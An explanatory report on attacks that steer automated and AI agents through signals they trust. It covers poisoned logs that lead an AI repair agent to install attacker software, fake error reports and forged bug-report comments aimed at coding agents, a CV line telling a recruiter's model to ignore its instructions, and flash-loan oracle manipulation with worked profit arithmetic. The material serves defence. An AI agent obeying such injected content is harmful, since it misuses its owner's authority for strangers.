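# Attacks on autonomous agents through the signals they trust

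## What does it mean to attack an agent through a signal it trusts?

Many computer systems act automatically on information they receive. They restart a server when errors rise, or lend money when a borrower's collateral is worth enough. An attack through a trusted signal feeds such a system false or misleading information so that it uses its legitimate permissions to do something its owner did not want, which means the attacker does not have to break in.

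*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, demonstrates such an attack on a test installation of a social network where an AI program handled repairs (AIOps means using AI to run computer systems). The researchers sent the site many requests that were bound to fail, which any visitor could have done. Some asked to follow a nonexistent user, with a sentence in place of the username that blamed the errors on the web server and recommended upgrading it from a particular software source. The site logged these requests, including the false usernames, as it logged any other failure. The failures raised an alert that started the repair program, which read the logs, acted on the planted explanation and upgraded the server from the source the attackers had chosen.

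In this report, an agent is software that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out. A lending program on a blockchain is an agent even if it decides only by comparing two numbers. An AI agent chooses with a language model, so it can work from material that no fixed rule could handle, such as a page of logs or a customer's complaint. Both kinds usually have standing authority, which is permission the owner grants in advance so that the agent can act without asking each time.

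The agent relies on an upstream signal, which is information from outside the agent, to decide whether to act. The repair program relies on telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and request traces that a computer system records about itself. The lending program relies on a price oracle, a service or formula that supplies programs on a blockchain with the value of an asset. Telemetry comes from outside the agent but from the company's own machines, which is probably a good part of why people trust it.

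Some upstream signals are also outsider-writable inputs, meaning that someone without privileges can influence them through ordinary, permitted use of a service. A visitor adds to a log by requesting a page, and a trader moves a price by trading. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) examines another example, the error reports that applications send to the monitoring service Sentry. Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that the identifier that lets an application file these reports is often in a website's public source code, by design. Anyone who copies it can report an error that never happened. Tenet found 2,388 organisations vulnerable to this attack.

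### The loop, and permission in advance

All these agents observe, decide and act in a repeating loop. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, traces this loop to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who broke a fighter pilot's decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

An AI agent works in a loop, using a single growing text that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the agent context in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The text begins with the developer's instructions, and the agent then adds the user's request. The language model reads the text and picks a tool to call, such as one that fetches emails or runs a command. The agent adds the tool's response to the text, and the model reads it all again before choosing the next step. This repeats until the model judges the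 task complete. So when a tool fetches an outsider's email, the outsider's words enter the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's request.

Owners grant permission in advance because approving every action would take away most of what they wanted from an agent. Pasquini and colleagues list faster responses and lower operating costs among the attractions of automated repair. Bucci points out in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that when a system requires approval for everything, however trivial, people receive more requests than they can bear, and the rational response is to grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. Permissions without an end date then accumulate and remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. Bucci's concern is "the valid request made for an invalid reason", which can occur while every part of the system works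 as designed.

Some owners require a human to approve the agent's proposals. This helps less than one might hope, because an attacker can choose a harmful remedy that looks routine, as Pasquini and colleagues deliberately did. When no human reviews the proposals, the agent's speed is also a risk. As Schneier on Security puts it, "The faster the loop, the less time for verification."

When an owner authorizes an agent in advance to respond to a certain pattern in a signal, anyone who can produce that pattern gains some say over when the agent acts. This is safe only if the pattern appears exactly when the facts it is meant to indicate are true, an assumption owners seldom write down. According to Pasquini and colleagues, earlier research on AI repair agents also assumed that telemetry was faithful.

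A log can be a faithful record of events and still mislead an agent about their cause. The social network's log accurately recorded that somebody had asked to follow a user with that name, but it was worthless for diagnosing the web server. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud logs. Clients choose the names of the objects they request, along with several other logged fields. A provider that records these accurately, as it should, therefore passes an attacker's words on to every program that later reads the log. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes the more general point that an agent can stick closely to its evidence and still act wrongly if the evidence is false or incomplete.

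The assumption that an adversary can write to telemetry is recent. In July 2026, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* still presented it as unusual and said it ought to become standard. By November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) simply stated it.

The repair program lacked both provenance and integrity labels. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it. An integrity label marks how far the data's source is trusted, and software can check it before allowing an action. In the social network's log, the visitor's sentence and the server's own error message appeared in one line with no mark between them.

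### Hardy's compiler

People have long observed that a program can do harm with authority it legitimately holds. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

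The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had its licence and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. If the compiler had refused to write in other directories, it would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have singled out SYSX because the name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some users had a right to write there. A check for the name BILL would have protected one sensitive file and left the others exposed. More elaborate rules did not help much either. The last time Hardy wrote down the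 conditions under which a program could open a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". The output code was correct until the staff added the licence.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority: the user who ran it and its licence. It needed the user's authority to write debugging output and the licence's to write statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it.

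Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) calls the kind of authority the compiler had "ambient authority", meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is authorized. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting a credential. The paper defines a deputy as any program that manages authority from several sources. A deputy becomes confused when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately. The paper stresses that the compiler was entitled to write to the billing file, but did so for the wrong purpose.

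The repair program is also a confused deputy, in the broad sense of a program that someone leads to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's compiler, however, received no false information. The user really did want the output in the file they named, and the compiler was wrong only about whose permission covered the request. The attackers on the social network asked the repair program for nothing. They gave it a false account of the facts, and it then used the right authority, the owner's, for the right purpose, repairing the owner's site. A modern deputy can therefore be wrong about the facts as well as about whose request it serves. Keeping the two sources of authority separate would have saved Tymshare's billing records, but it would not by itself have exposed the false diagnosis.

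*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other changes since Hardy's day. A language model's choices are probabilistic and depend on how its input is worded. Authority now passes along a chain of people, agents and services, so the last service can verify who is calling but can't tell that a stranger's email prompted the call. The hostile request now arrives inside a document or a tool's response, whereas in Hardy's case it was an explicit command.

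Writers on AI agents use Hardy's term in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where a known user gets an agent to access something the user is not allowed to access, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everybody's salary and the agent provides it. That is very close to the compiler story, but it would exclude the attack on the social network. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any agent that injected content steers into using legitimate authority for an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broader usage suits attacks through signals better, because in most of them the attacker never speaks to the agent.

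### Break-ins and injections

Four different attacks can end in the same harmful command.

The attacker may break into the agent's own system. *Delegation Without Trust* gives the example of a thief who takes an access token from an agent and uses it elsewhere, acting in the agent's place without deceiving it. The attacker may instead break into the supplier of the signal, without intruding on the agent's owner. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which deals with agents that manage clusters of servers, includes an attacker who takes over a tool server that the agent consults and can change the server's answers at any time.

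The other two attacks need no break-in. Instruction injection places text in data so that a language model mistakes it for a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Data injection places false data so that an agent mistakes it for a trusted record and acts on it within its normal task. Choi and colleagues crafted a comment on a public bug report so that a coding agent would think one of the project's maintainers had written it. The agent acted on the comment while doing the job its user had given it.

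Instruction injection and data injection are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may do little against the other. When Choi and colleagues tested both against agents with recent protections, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of attempts and data injection in up to 50 per cent.

This report is mainly about attacks by outsiders who use only permitted channels. These include both kinds of injection, and also attacks on agents that contain no language model, such as a trader moving a price that a lending program reads. Break-ins are included mainly for comparison. Many real attacks, however, fall on the border between these categories.

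The planted sentence in the attack on the social network combined a false fact, the supposed cause of the errors, with a recommendation that works rather like an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish this attack from ordinary prompt injection because it leaves the agent's goal unchanged but offers a bad way to reach it. In their tests, the agents usually flagged standard injected commands as suspicious but let the false diagnosis through. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) calls the same experiment an "input integrity attack". *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for hostile content that sways an agent's decision without looking like a command. An agent has to read data to decide anything, so the possibility of such manipulation never quite goes away. The fake Sentry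 report mixes false information and instructions differently, by putting the instructions inside a false error record.

A manipulated price is also an awkward case. It need not be false in any ordinary sense, because the trades behind it may be real. The lending program is misled because it infers from the latest price what the collateral would sell for.

Some attackers are also only partly outsiders. Hardy's user had an account at Tymshare and was allowed to run the compiler. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* puts such people in a separate category, low-privilege insiders, who may make requests of an agent and try to use it to exceed their own authority.

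It can be hard to tell from the evidence whether an attacker broke into a system or used it as permitted. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked for other users. An attacker fakes failures for the secure libraries and successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The attacker might have tampered with the records on their way to the agent, which would be an intrusion, or might have filed many false reports as an ordinary customer. The paper proposes checks for both. One compares the events that users' software sent with those that arrived, and another looks for a single account behind a suspicious share of the results, such as 90 per cent of the failures reported for one tool.

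## How does an outsider's signal become the agent's action without a break-in?

These attacks usually take five steps. The attacker learns what the agent reacts to, finds an input that the agent reads and outsiders can write to, changes or forges the signal, waits for the agent to act or prompts it to, and collects the benefit. The steps can overlap. On the social network, the same failed requests both planted the false explanation and set off the repair program.

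### From learning the rule to collecting the benefit

An outsider can learn what some agents react to by reading an advertisement, since a shop that matches its rivals' prices wants customers to know. When the owner keeps the rule private, an outsider can often work it out by trial. The artist Simon Weckert did this with Google Maps, which infers traffic jams from the phones on a street. He pulled a handcart holding 99 phones along the road until the map showed a jam. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. Weckert found that Maps showed no jam if the cart stood still.

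Some Amazon sellers suspect that their competitors have worked out a rule in much the same way. PPC Land, a marketing news site, relays one seller's claim that people post fake reviews containing words that make Amazon's software automatically suppress a product listing. The reviews are vague and often make no sense, which the seller takes as a sign that the reviewers were writing for the software. The seller is guessing and has a grievance, but if the guess is right, the attack takes few resources.

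With an AI agent, the attacker may also need to know how the agent lays out its data. Choi and colleagues found this was seldom much of an obstacle. The coding agents they attacked read GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs, through tools whose source code is public. Three web-browsing agents numbered page elements in sequence, so an attacker could predict the number of the button they wanted the agent to press. A fourth, ChatGPT Atlas, gave each element a random identifier, and the attack on it failed.

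Attackers can also improve with practice if they see how the agent responds. *PIPES* (2026), a paper on protecting what agents perceive, assumes an attacker who controls a single value in one tool's response, which may be all an attacker needs against a pricing agent. This attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions, the tools or the rest of the response, but can revise the value between attempts using any feedback from the agent or its defences.

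The attacker must next find an input that an outsider can write to. Pasquini and colleagues partly automated this search in an attack tool called AIOpsDoom. Owners easily overlook fields they consider labels or remarks. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) describes two staged demonstrations. In one, researchers put instructions in the descriptive tags of a cloud server, and an AI agent that fixes security problems followed them. In the other, the instructions reached a customer service agent through the comment field of an order, where customers normally write things like "please leave at the door". *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, adds news articles, social media posts, crypto token names and blockchain transaction memos to these inputs.

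Some agents watch their inputs all the time, so the attacker only has to wait. Others start when a particular event occurs, and an outsider may be able to cause that event. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* presents an AI agent that starts investigating when somebody touches a decoy, a storage area in a company's cloud account that exists only as bait. If the decoy accepts new files, an outsider who writes a file to it also starts the agent that will read the file. By contrast, a comment planted on a bug report does nothing until a developer asks a coding agent to look at that bug. The delay can be even longer when an agent keeps a memory between sessions. Mao and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent stores a false record and acts on it in a later session.

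The attacker may benefit from something the agent hands over, such as cheap goods or a secret, but can also benefit indirectly from the agent's action. Someone who already owns a token can profit when a trading agent buys it and the price rises. A seller can gain customers when a competitor's listing disappears, without receiving anything from Amazon. In such cases the agent's owner may never deal with the attacker.

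### Three ways to move a signal

An attacker can cause real events that cross the agent's threshold, supply a false value through a genuine channel, or forge the marks of a trusted source.

Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, raised fares by going offline together. Both companies' software uses surge pricing, which raises fares when there are too few drivers for the passengers who want rides. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who said they knew when the planes landed and switched off their apps five minutes before. They stayed offline until fares had risen enough. The software counted the online drivers accurately, but the count was misleading because the missing drivers were still at the airport, ready to work for a higher fare.

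Weckert's cart worked similarly. The phones really were moving slowly along the street, but there was no queue of cars around them. The New Daily (2020) reports that Maps inferred a large jam and changed its directions, which could send real drivers down other streets.

Supplying a false value is usually easier, because the attacker only has to make the report. Amazon's product pages have a form for shoppers to report a lower price elsewhere. On Amazon's seller forum, Seller_Ef3AxArL6bVjT, in *Buy box lost and listing not buyable technical glitch in Amazon*, complains that competitors' bots fill in this form with invented prices. According to the seller, the reports appear to trigger an automatic penalty that removes the listing's "buy box", the main purchase button on the page. The seller estimates the loss at about 200,000 pounds, but is inferring from outside the company what Amazon's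 software does.

A better-documented case comes from Walmart in 2014, just after the company announced that all its stores would match online retailers' prices, including Amazon's. Retail Dive reports that shoppers created pages on Amazon's marketplace, where outside sellers can list goods, offering 400-dollar PlayStation 4 consoles for 50 to 100 dollars. Several Walmart employees matched the price. Amazon usually spots such listings quickly, according to International Business Times' *Wal-Mart Got Scammed Into Massive PS4 Price Drop*, but a shopper needed one only long enough to take a screenshot and print it. The stores were not agents in this report's sense, because humans made the decisions, but the employees were applying a rule their employer had set in advance to input that a stranger could write.

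In a forgery, the attacker also misrepresents who supplied the information. Choi et al. give the example of an email whose body contains text formatted like a second email from a colleague's address. The mail software correctly treats the whole body as part of one message from the attacker. A language model may read it as two messages and trust the one that seems to come from the colleague.

Programmers have long known how to stop this trick in ordinary software, which separates fields with exact punctuation. They "escape" the punctuation in a stranger's text by adding a character that marks it as content. A language model identifies structure by resemblance, and Choi and colleagues found that it often treats even escaped punctuation as structure. Across six models, the forgeries succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts on JSON, a common format for structured records, and in 33.3 to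 100 per cent on web page data.

The best check depends on which of these methods the attacker uses. Verifying the sender would expose the forged colleague, but it would not have helped against the airport drivers, who were who they claimed to be. Looking up a rival's price independently would expose an invented one, but checking the locations of Weckert's phones would not have exposed him, because the phones were where they reported being.

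### Channels that have to accept strangers

None of these attackers had to break in, because the channels they used exist to take information from people the owner does not know. An error-reporting service has to accept reports from software on strangers' machines, since many of the errors happen there, and the Agentjacking attack relied on this to submit fake Sentry reports. A support desk takes complaints from new customers, and a shop takes orders from anyone who can pay. A review site needs strangers' opinions to be useful, and a market price comes from trades among people who mostly do not know each other.

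An essay on Schneier on Security describes the dilemma: "We want adversaries inside our loop because that's where the data are." It contrasts AI agents with Boyd's fighter pilots. Stealth and jamming could fool a pilot's radar, but physics limited what a radar return could show, whereas a text can make any claim. This difference is greatest for false values and forged marks. It is smaller for Weckert's attack, which required him to find 99 phones and walk with them.

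Owners can narrow a channel, but they lose some genuine information when they do. Within days of the PlayStation purchases, Walmart limited price matching to 30 large online retailers. According to Engadget's *Walmart's Amazon price-match policy is less open to abuse now* (2014), the new policy excluded marketplace vendors and other third-party sellers, auction sites and retailers that require a membership. This stopped customers from using fake marketplace pages, but it also stopped them from using real bargains from small sellers.

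### What the usual controls test

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* explains why an attack that starts with a support ticket may get past all of the several security controls a company normally has around an agent. In Park's scenario, an AI agent sorts the tickets and has access to the company's database. One ticket contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and posts the database's authentication tokens, which work much like passwords, in a public comment thread. Park works for the security company Trend Micro, which has an interest in persuading customers that their existing defences fall short, but readers can check the argument for each control.

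A login check tests whether a caller is who they claim to be. The agent passes because it logs in to its own account with the right credentials. The attacker logs in under their own name or uses a form that requires no login. Schneider stresses that this attacker, unlike someone who steals a token, never touches the agent's credentials. Replacing the agent's token would lock out a thief, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the agent will still read the next malicious ticket.

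Permission checks come next. They test whether an account may perform an action on a resource, regardless of what prompted the request. The harmful action passes because it falls within the permissions the owner gave the agent to do its job. Park says that companies usually assign permissions by role, and that a role determines which database tables an agent can reach but not which rows. This isn't true of every database, since some can restrict access by row. Finer permissions would reduce the harm, but an agent that handles every customer's tickets still needs access to every customer's records.

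Malware scanners examine files for known malicious code and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program starting up. Park describes an attack in which a support ticket, which is only text, leads the agent to encrypt every email address in a customer table, as ransomware would. The agent uses the database's own encryption functions, so no new program appears on the machine. A scanner may still recognise the attacker's software when the agent's final action is to install it, as on the social network, because there is a file to examine. There is nothing for it to examine when the final action is a price change.

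Network filters check where traffic comes from, where it is going and whether its content resembles a known attack. A web application firewall, for example, looks for the odd characters and malformed requests that attackers use to exploit website bugs. Park's ticket contains none of these. It arrives as an ordinary customer message and is stored in the database, where it has no effect until the agent reads it. The agent's later connections go to systems it uses every day. A filter might do better against an attacker who has to send many requests, because it can limit how many it accepts from one visitor.

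Audit logs differ from the other controls because they record actions for later review and do not normally block anything. In Park's scenario, the log shows the agent performing routine operations under its own account. Schneider likewise reports that in the demonstrations with server tags and order comments, the logs contained no sign of stolen credentials or of an account gaining new privileges. One explanation, from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, is that faults in conventional software tend to have explicit symptoms that match known patterns, while an attack on a language model tends to show only in context.

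An investigator would need a log that connects each action to the information behind it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* proposes recording the source, author and age of each document an agent retrieves, along with a fingerprint of the text. Schneider wants companies to log where each input came from and how much they trust that source, alongside the action that followed.

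Schneier on Security concludes that such an attack "is indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation". This is true of each event on its own, but a combination of events can still look strange. For example, a new seller appears, a price drops to its lowest permitted level, and within the hour one customer orders 200 units. Each event is ordinary for a shop, but someone who saw all three together would probably ask questions. Four of the five controls examine the events separately, and the fifth, the log, relies on a human to connect them.

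### When the attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth trying when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of moving the signal plus the expected penalty. With *p* for the chance of success, *G* for the gain, *C* for the cost and *E* for the expected penalty, the condition is:

*p* × *G* > *C* + *E*

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. It need not involve a court. Youn reports that Lyft threatened to remove drivers from its service for tampering with surge pricing, which for a full-time driver would mean losing a livelihood. Moving the signal cost drivers only the fares they missed while their apps were off.

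In an invented example, a shop sells a product for 100 euros, and its pricing agent is allowed to match a rival's price down to 20 per cent off. An attacker puts up a fake rival listing at 80 euros. Setting up the listing costs the attacker 80 euros. The agent lowers the shop's price to 80 euros, and the attacker buys 200 units for 16,000 euros and resells them at 95 euros each, for 19,000 euros. Ignoring resale fees, the attacker gains 3,000 euros, or 2,920 after paying for the listing.

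The agent stayed within its authority. The owner had decided that a 20 per cent discount was acceptable when a competitor charged that little, and the agent never discounted further. The owner had not considered that someone might pay to trigger the discount.

The attacker does not need to be confident of success. If there were no penalty, the attack would be profitable on average whenever its chance of success was above 80 divided by 3,000, or about 2.7 per cent. The threshold is this low because the attacker risks only the 80 euros and keeps the other 16,000 in the bank until the lower price appears on the shop's public website.

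The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that resist most attacks. Park asks who wins if a model refuses nine times out of ten. With the shop's figures, each attempt is worth 300 euros on average to the attacker and costs 80. But failed attempts may alert the owner, so the expected penalty can grow with each failure.

Penalties would have to be fairly severe to make the attack unprofitable. If the attack has an even chance of working, its expected gain is 1,500 euros, and it is profitable unless the expected penalty exceeds 1,420 euros. An attacker who sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would be deterred only by a penalty above 14,200 euros.

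The listing costs 80 euros whether the attacker buys one unit or 200, and each unit brings in 15 euros, so the attacker profits from the sixth unit on. A purchase cap of five would leave the attacker 5 euros short. Signals that take real events to move are less favourable to attackers in this respect. For example, someone who props up a market price by buying usually has to spend more the further they push it and the longer they hold it there.

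The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the harm. If the shop would otherwise have sold those 200 units at full price, it loses 4,000 euros, of which 3,000 go to the attacker and 1,000 to the people who bought at 95 instead of 100. It loses more on every ordinary customer who buys at 80 euros while the fake listing is up. A competitor who wanted the shop to lose money might therefore carry out an attack that would be unprofitable for a reseller.

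The Walmart shoppers had even better odds than the invented attacker. With only a fake page and a printout, they could buy a $400 console for $89.99, saving about $310. According to Engadget, a Walmart spokesperson would not disclose the amount involved but said it was significant enough for the company to change its policy quickly.

### "Bad data in, bad result out"

The pricing agent applied its rule correctly, and accurate information about rivals would have prevented the loss. A sceptic could therefore argue, with some justification, that this is the ordinary problem of programs producing bad results from bad data, and that the cure is better data.

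The usual ways of coping with bad data assume that errors occur by chance, but an adversary chooses both the error and its timing. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, draws this distinction for the protocols that computers use to identify one another over a network. It compares "Murphy's" computer with "Satan's", whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that reliable software has to withstand random faults, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for the worst possible failure and can cause it repeatedly.

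Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity system in which customers bought a token from a shop and used it to load credit into their meter at home. The designers had protected the amount of credit on the token but not the tariff code, which set the price of each unit of electricity. People could then produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. A random fault in the tariff code could just as easily have raised the price or produced a meaningless code, and customers would soon have complained. The forgers chose an error that helped them, so they had no reason to report it.

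Timing makes a similar difference in the invented shop. Suppose an honest rival mistypes a price as 80 euros for a day, and the shop sells five units and loses 100 euros. The attacker's listing shows the same wrong price and triggers the same rule, but the attacker is waiting to buy 200 units, so the shop loses 4,000 euros. The owner could not have foreseen a loss of that size from a year of records about accidental errors.

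In some markets the timing is a matter of seconds. Mao and colleagues describe "sandwich" attacks on blockchain exchanges, where other traders can see an agent's purchase before it goes through. The attacker buys first, which pushes the price up, lets the agent buy at the higher price, and then sells. The attacker distorts the price only at the moment the agent depends on it.

Collecting more data does not necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose the shop's agent cut its price only when three rivals had cut theirs. Three rivals would very rarely make honest mistakes on the same day, so this rule would deal well with accidents. But an attacker could spend 240 euros on three fake listings and still make a profit of 2,760.

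## How were earlier automatic systems triggered by manipulated signals?

These attacks do not require a language model. Blockchain lending programs, which follow fixed rules that anyone can read in advance, have lost a great deal of money to manipulated signals. An artist has fooled a traffic map, security researchers have made antivirus software delete harmless files, and another group has modelled a similar attack on a city's electricity supply.

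### A price that one buyer can quadruple

A lending program on a blockchain holds money that other people have deposited and lends it to anyone who leaves enough collateral. Nobody reviews the application. The program can't take a defaulting borrower to court, so it lends less than the collateral is worth, and it needs a price oracle to know what that is. As Qin, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), a common choice is the current price on an exchange that also runs on the blockchain. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run as programs on a blockchain.)

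Many of these exchanges use a pool of two assets instead of traders who quote prices. Anyone can pay in one asset and take out the other. In the simplest design, the constant-product exchange, the product of the two amounts in the pool stays the same through every trade, and the price is the ratio between them.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000,000 dollars. The quoted price is 1,000 dollars per token, and the product of the two amounts is one billion. An attacker pays in 1,000,000 dollars, so the pool now has 2,000,000 dollars. The product must stay at one billion, so the pool keeps 500 tokens and the attacker receives the other 500. The quoted price is now 2,000,000 divided by 500, or 4,000 dollars per token.

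The attacker paid an average of 2,000 dollars per token, but the quoted price is 4,000 dollars, the rate the next buyer would pay for a very small amount. A lender that relies on the quoted price values the attacker's 500 tokens at 2,000,000 dollars. If it lends 75 per cent of that value, the attacker can borrow 1,500,000 dollars, never repay it, and make a profit of 500,000 dollars before fees.

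The lender keeps the tokens, but other traders soon sell into the pool to profit from the high price. Their sales bring the price back to 1,000 dollars, so the collateral is worth 500,000 dollars and the lender has lost 1,000,000 dollars. The attacker got half of that money and those traders got the other half.

Lending less than the full value does protect against small distortions. If the attacker pays in *D* dollars, the pool already held *Y* dollars, and the program lends a share *c* of the collateral's value, the attacker's profit before fees is:

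*c* × *D* × (1 + *D*/*Y*) − *D*

At 75 per cent, this is positive only if the attacker pays in more than a third of what the pool held, which raises the price by a factor of about 1.8. In general, the price has to rise by a factor of more than 1/*c*². A lender that offers only 20 per cent is safe from this particular attack until the price has risen 25-fold, but if the pool holds 10,000 dollars, an attacker can cause that rise by paying in 40,000.

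Past the break-even point, the profit grows faster than the outlay. With 2,000,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000, the attacker in the example would make 2,500,000 if the lender had that much to lend.

The attacker still needs money to start with, and can get it through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within one blockchain transaction. A transaction on the Ethereum blockchain can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. If the borrower has not repaid by the last step, the whole transaction fails and the lender keeps the money. The lender therefore doesn't need collateral or need to know who the borrower is. Aave, one of the first services to advertise these loans, charged 0.09 per cent in 2020, or 900 dollars on a million.

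The all-or-nothing rule also helps the attacker because nobody else can trade between the steps of a transaction and push the price back before the lending program reads it.

### The two attacks on bZx

Attackers used flash loans against bZx, a lending and trading service on Ethereum, on 15 and 18 February 2020.

bZx let customers trade with borrowed money. A customer put down a deposit, and the program added several times as much from its lenders' funds. The first attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), put down 1,300 of it at bZx, and ordered a trade into WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. With the lenders' money added, bZx spent 5,638 ETH on Uniswap, a constant-product exchange whose pool held only 2,818 ETH. It paid about 110 ETH for each WBTC, which had cost 37 a moment earlier. The attacker had used another part of the flash loan as collateral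 to borrow 112 WBTC elsewhere, and now sold these into the same pool for 61 ETH each. Qin and colleagues calculate that the attacker was 1,194 ETH ahead after paying off the WBTC debt over the next two days, while bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ETH.

The attacker got bZx to buy at high prices with other people's money, and sold to it at the peak. The security company Quantstamp points out in *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* that this was not an oracle attack, since bZx did not misjudge the value of any collateral. bZx's code contained a check that would have cancelled a trade that left the customer owing more than the position was worth, but the program failed to invoke it properly.

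The second attack was an oracle attack and resembles the worked example. bZx took its prices from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH from bZx itself in a flash loan and spent 900 of it on those exchanges to buy sUSD, a token meant to be worth one US dollar. One ETH bought 268 sUSD before the attack, but only 106 to 109 on the two exchanges afterwards, so bZx valued sUSD at about two and a half times its market price.

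The attacker then bought most of the collateral at a third exchange, where the price had not moved. This was cheaper than the method in the worked example, where the attacker pays the inflated price for every token. The attacker put up 1,099,841 sUSD as collateral, worth about 4,099 ETH at the market price, and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept 2,381 ETH. The lenders lost 2,700 ETH, which is 319 ETH more than the attacker gained, because the attacker had overpaid by that amount on the first two exchanges to distort the price.

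Another reconstruction, mudit.blog's *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH*, gives nearly the same figures. It adds that the attacker left over 3,000 ETH of the flash loan unused because the third exchange had run out of sUSD. The attacker risked only the transaction fee, about 0.4 ETH, because a failure at any step would have reversed the whole transaction.

Both attackers could have taken more. Because bZx's rules and the state of every exchange were public, Qin and colleagues could write a program to search for the most profitable amounts, and it found them in about 13 milliseconds. They tested the program's solution for the second attack on a private copy of the blockchain, where it made 6,262 ETH. That version needed more computation than Ethereum allowed in one block at the time, but a smaller version that would probably have fit within the limit still made 4,167 ETH.

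*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) attributes bZx's weakness to using oracle prices without validating them. According to The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020), bZx switched to reference prices from Chainlink, a specialist oracle service, and planned to add other sources later, including a new version of Uniswap that could supply time-averaged prices. bZx co-founder Kyle Kistner also promised audits of the code and the economics. He thought an economic audit would have been especially useful against the second attack. This is plausible because the lending code did what its programmers intended.

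### Losses since then

Lenders may have become better at resisting price manipulation for a while. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*, reports on a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger that found 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of 1.211 billion dollars. Up to January 2022, attacks on price feeds accounted for 72 per cent of losses and flaws in the programs' logic for the other 28 per cent. After that, the share from price feeds fell to 45 per cent. Either better oracles or attackers finding easier targets would explain the change.

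Price manipulation has since come back through tokens that hardly anyone trades, whose prices an attacker can move without a flash loan. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) counts 32 price-manipulation attacks from January through August 2026, more than in any earlier full year. They made up about one in eight cryptocurrency hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022.

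The largest price-manipulation attack of that August hit Tectonic, a lending program on the Cronos blockchain. Tectonic accepted its own token, TONIC, as collateral, although people had traded only about 305,000 dollars' worth of it in the previous week. The attacker raised TONIC's price roughly 100-fold in about 20 minutes and borrowed other assets against it. Tectonic lent only 20 per cent of TONIC's value, but by the arithmetic above, that limit stops protecting a lender once the price has risen 25-fold.

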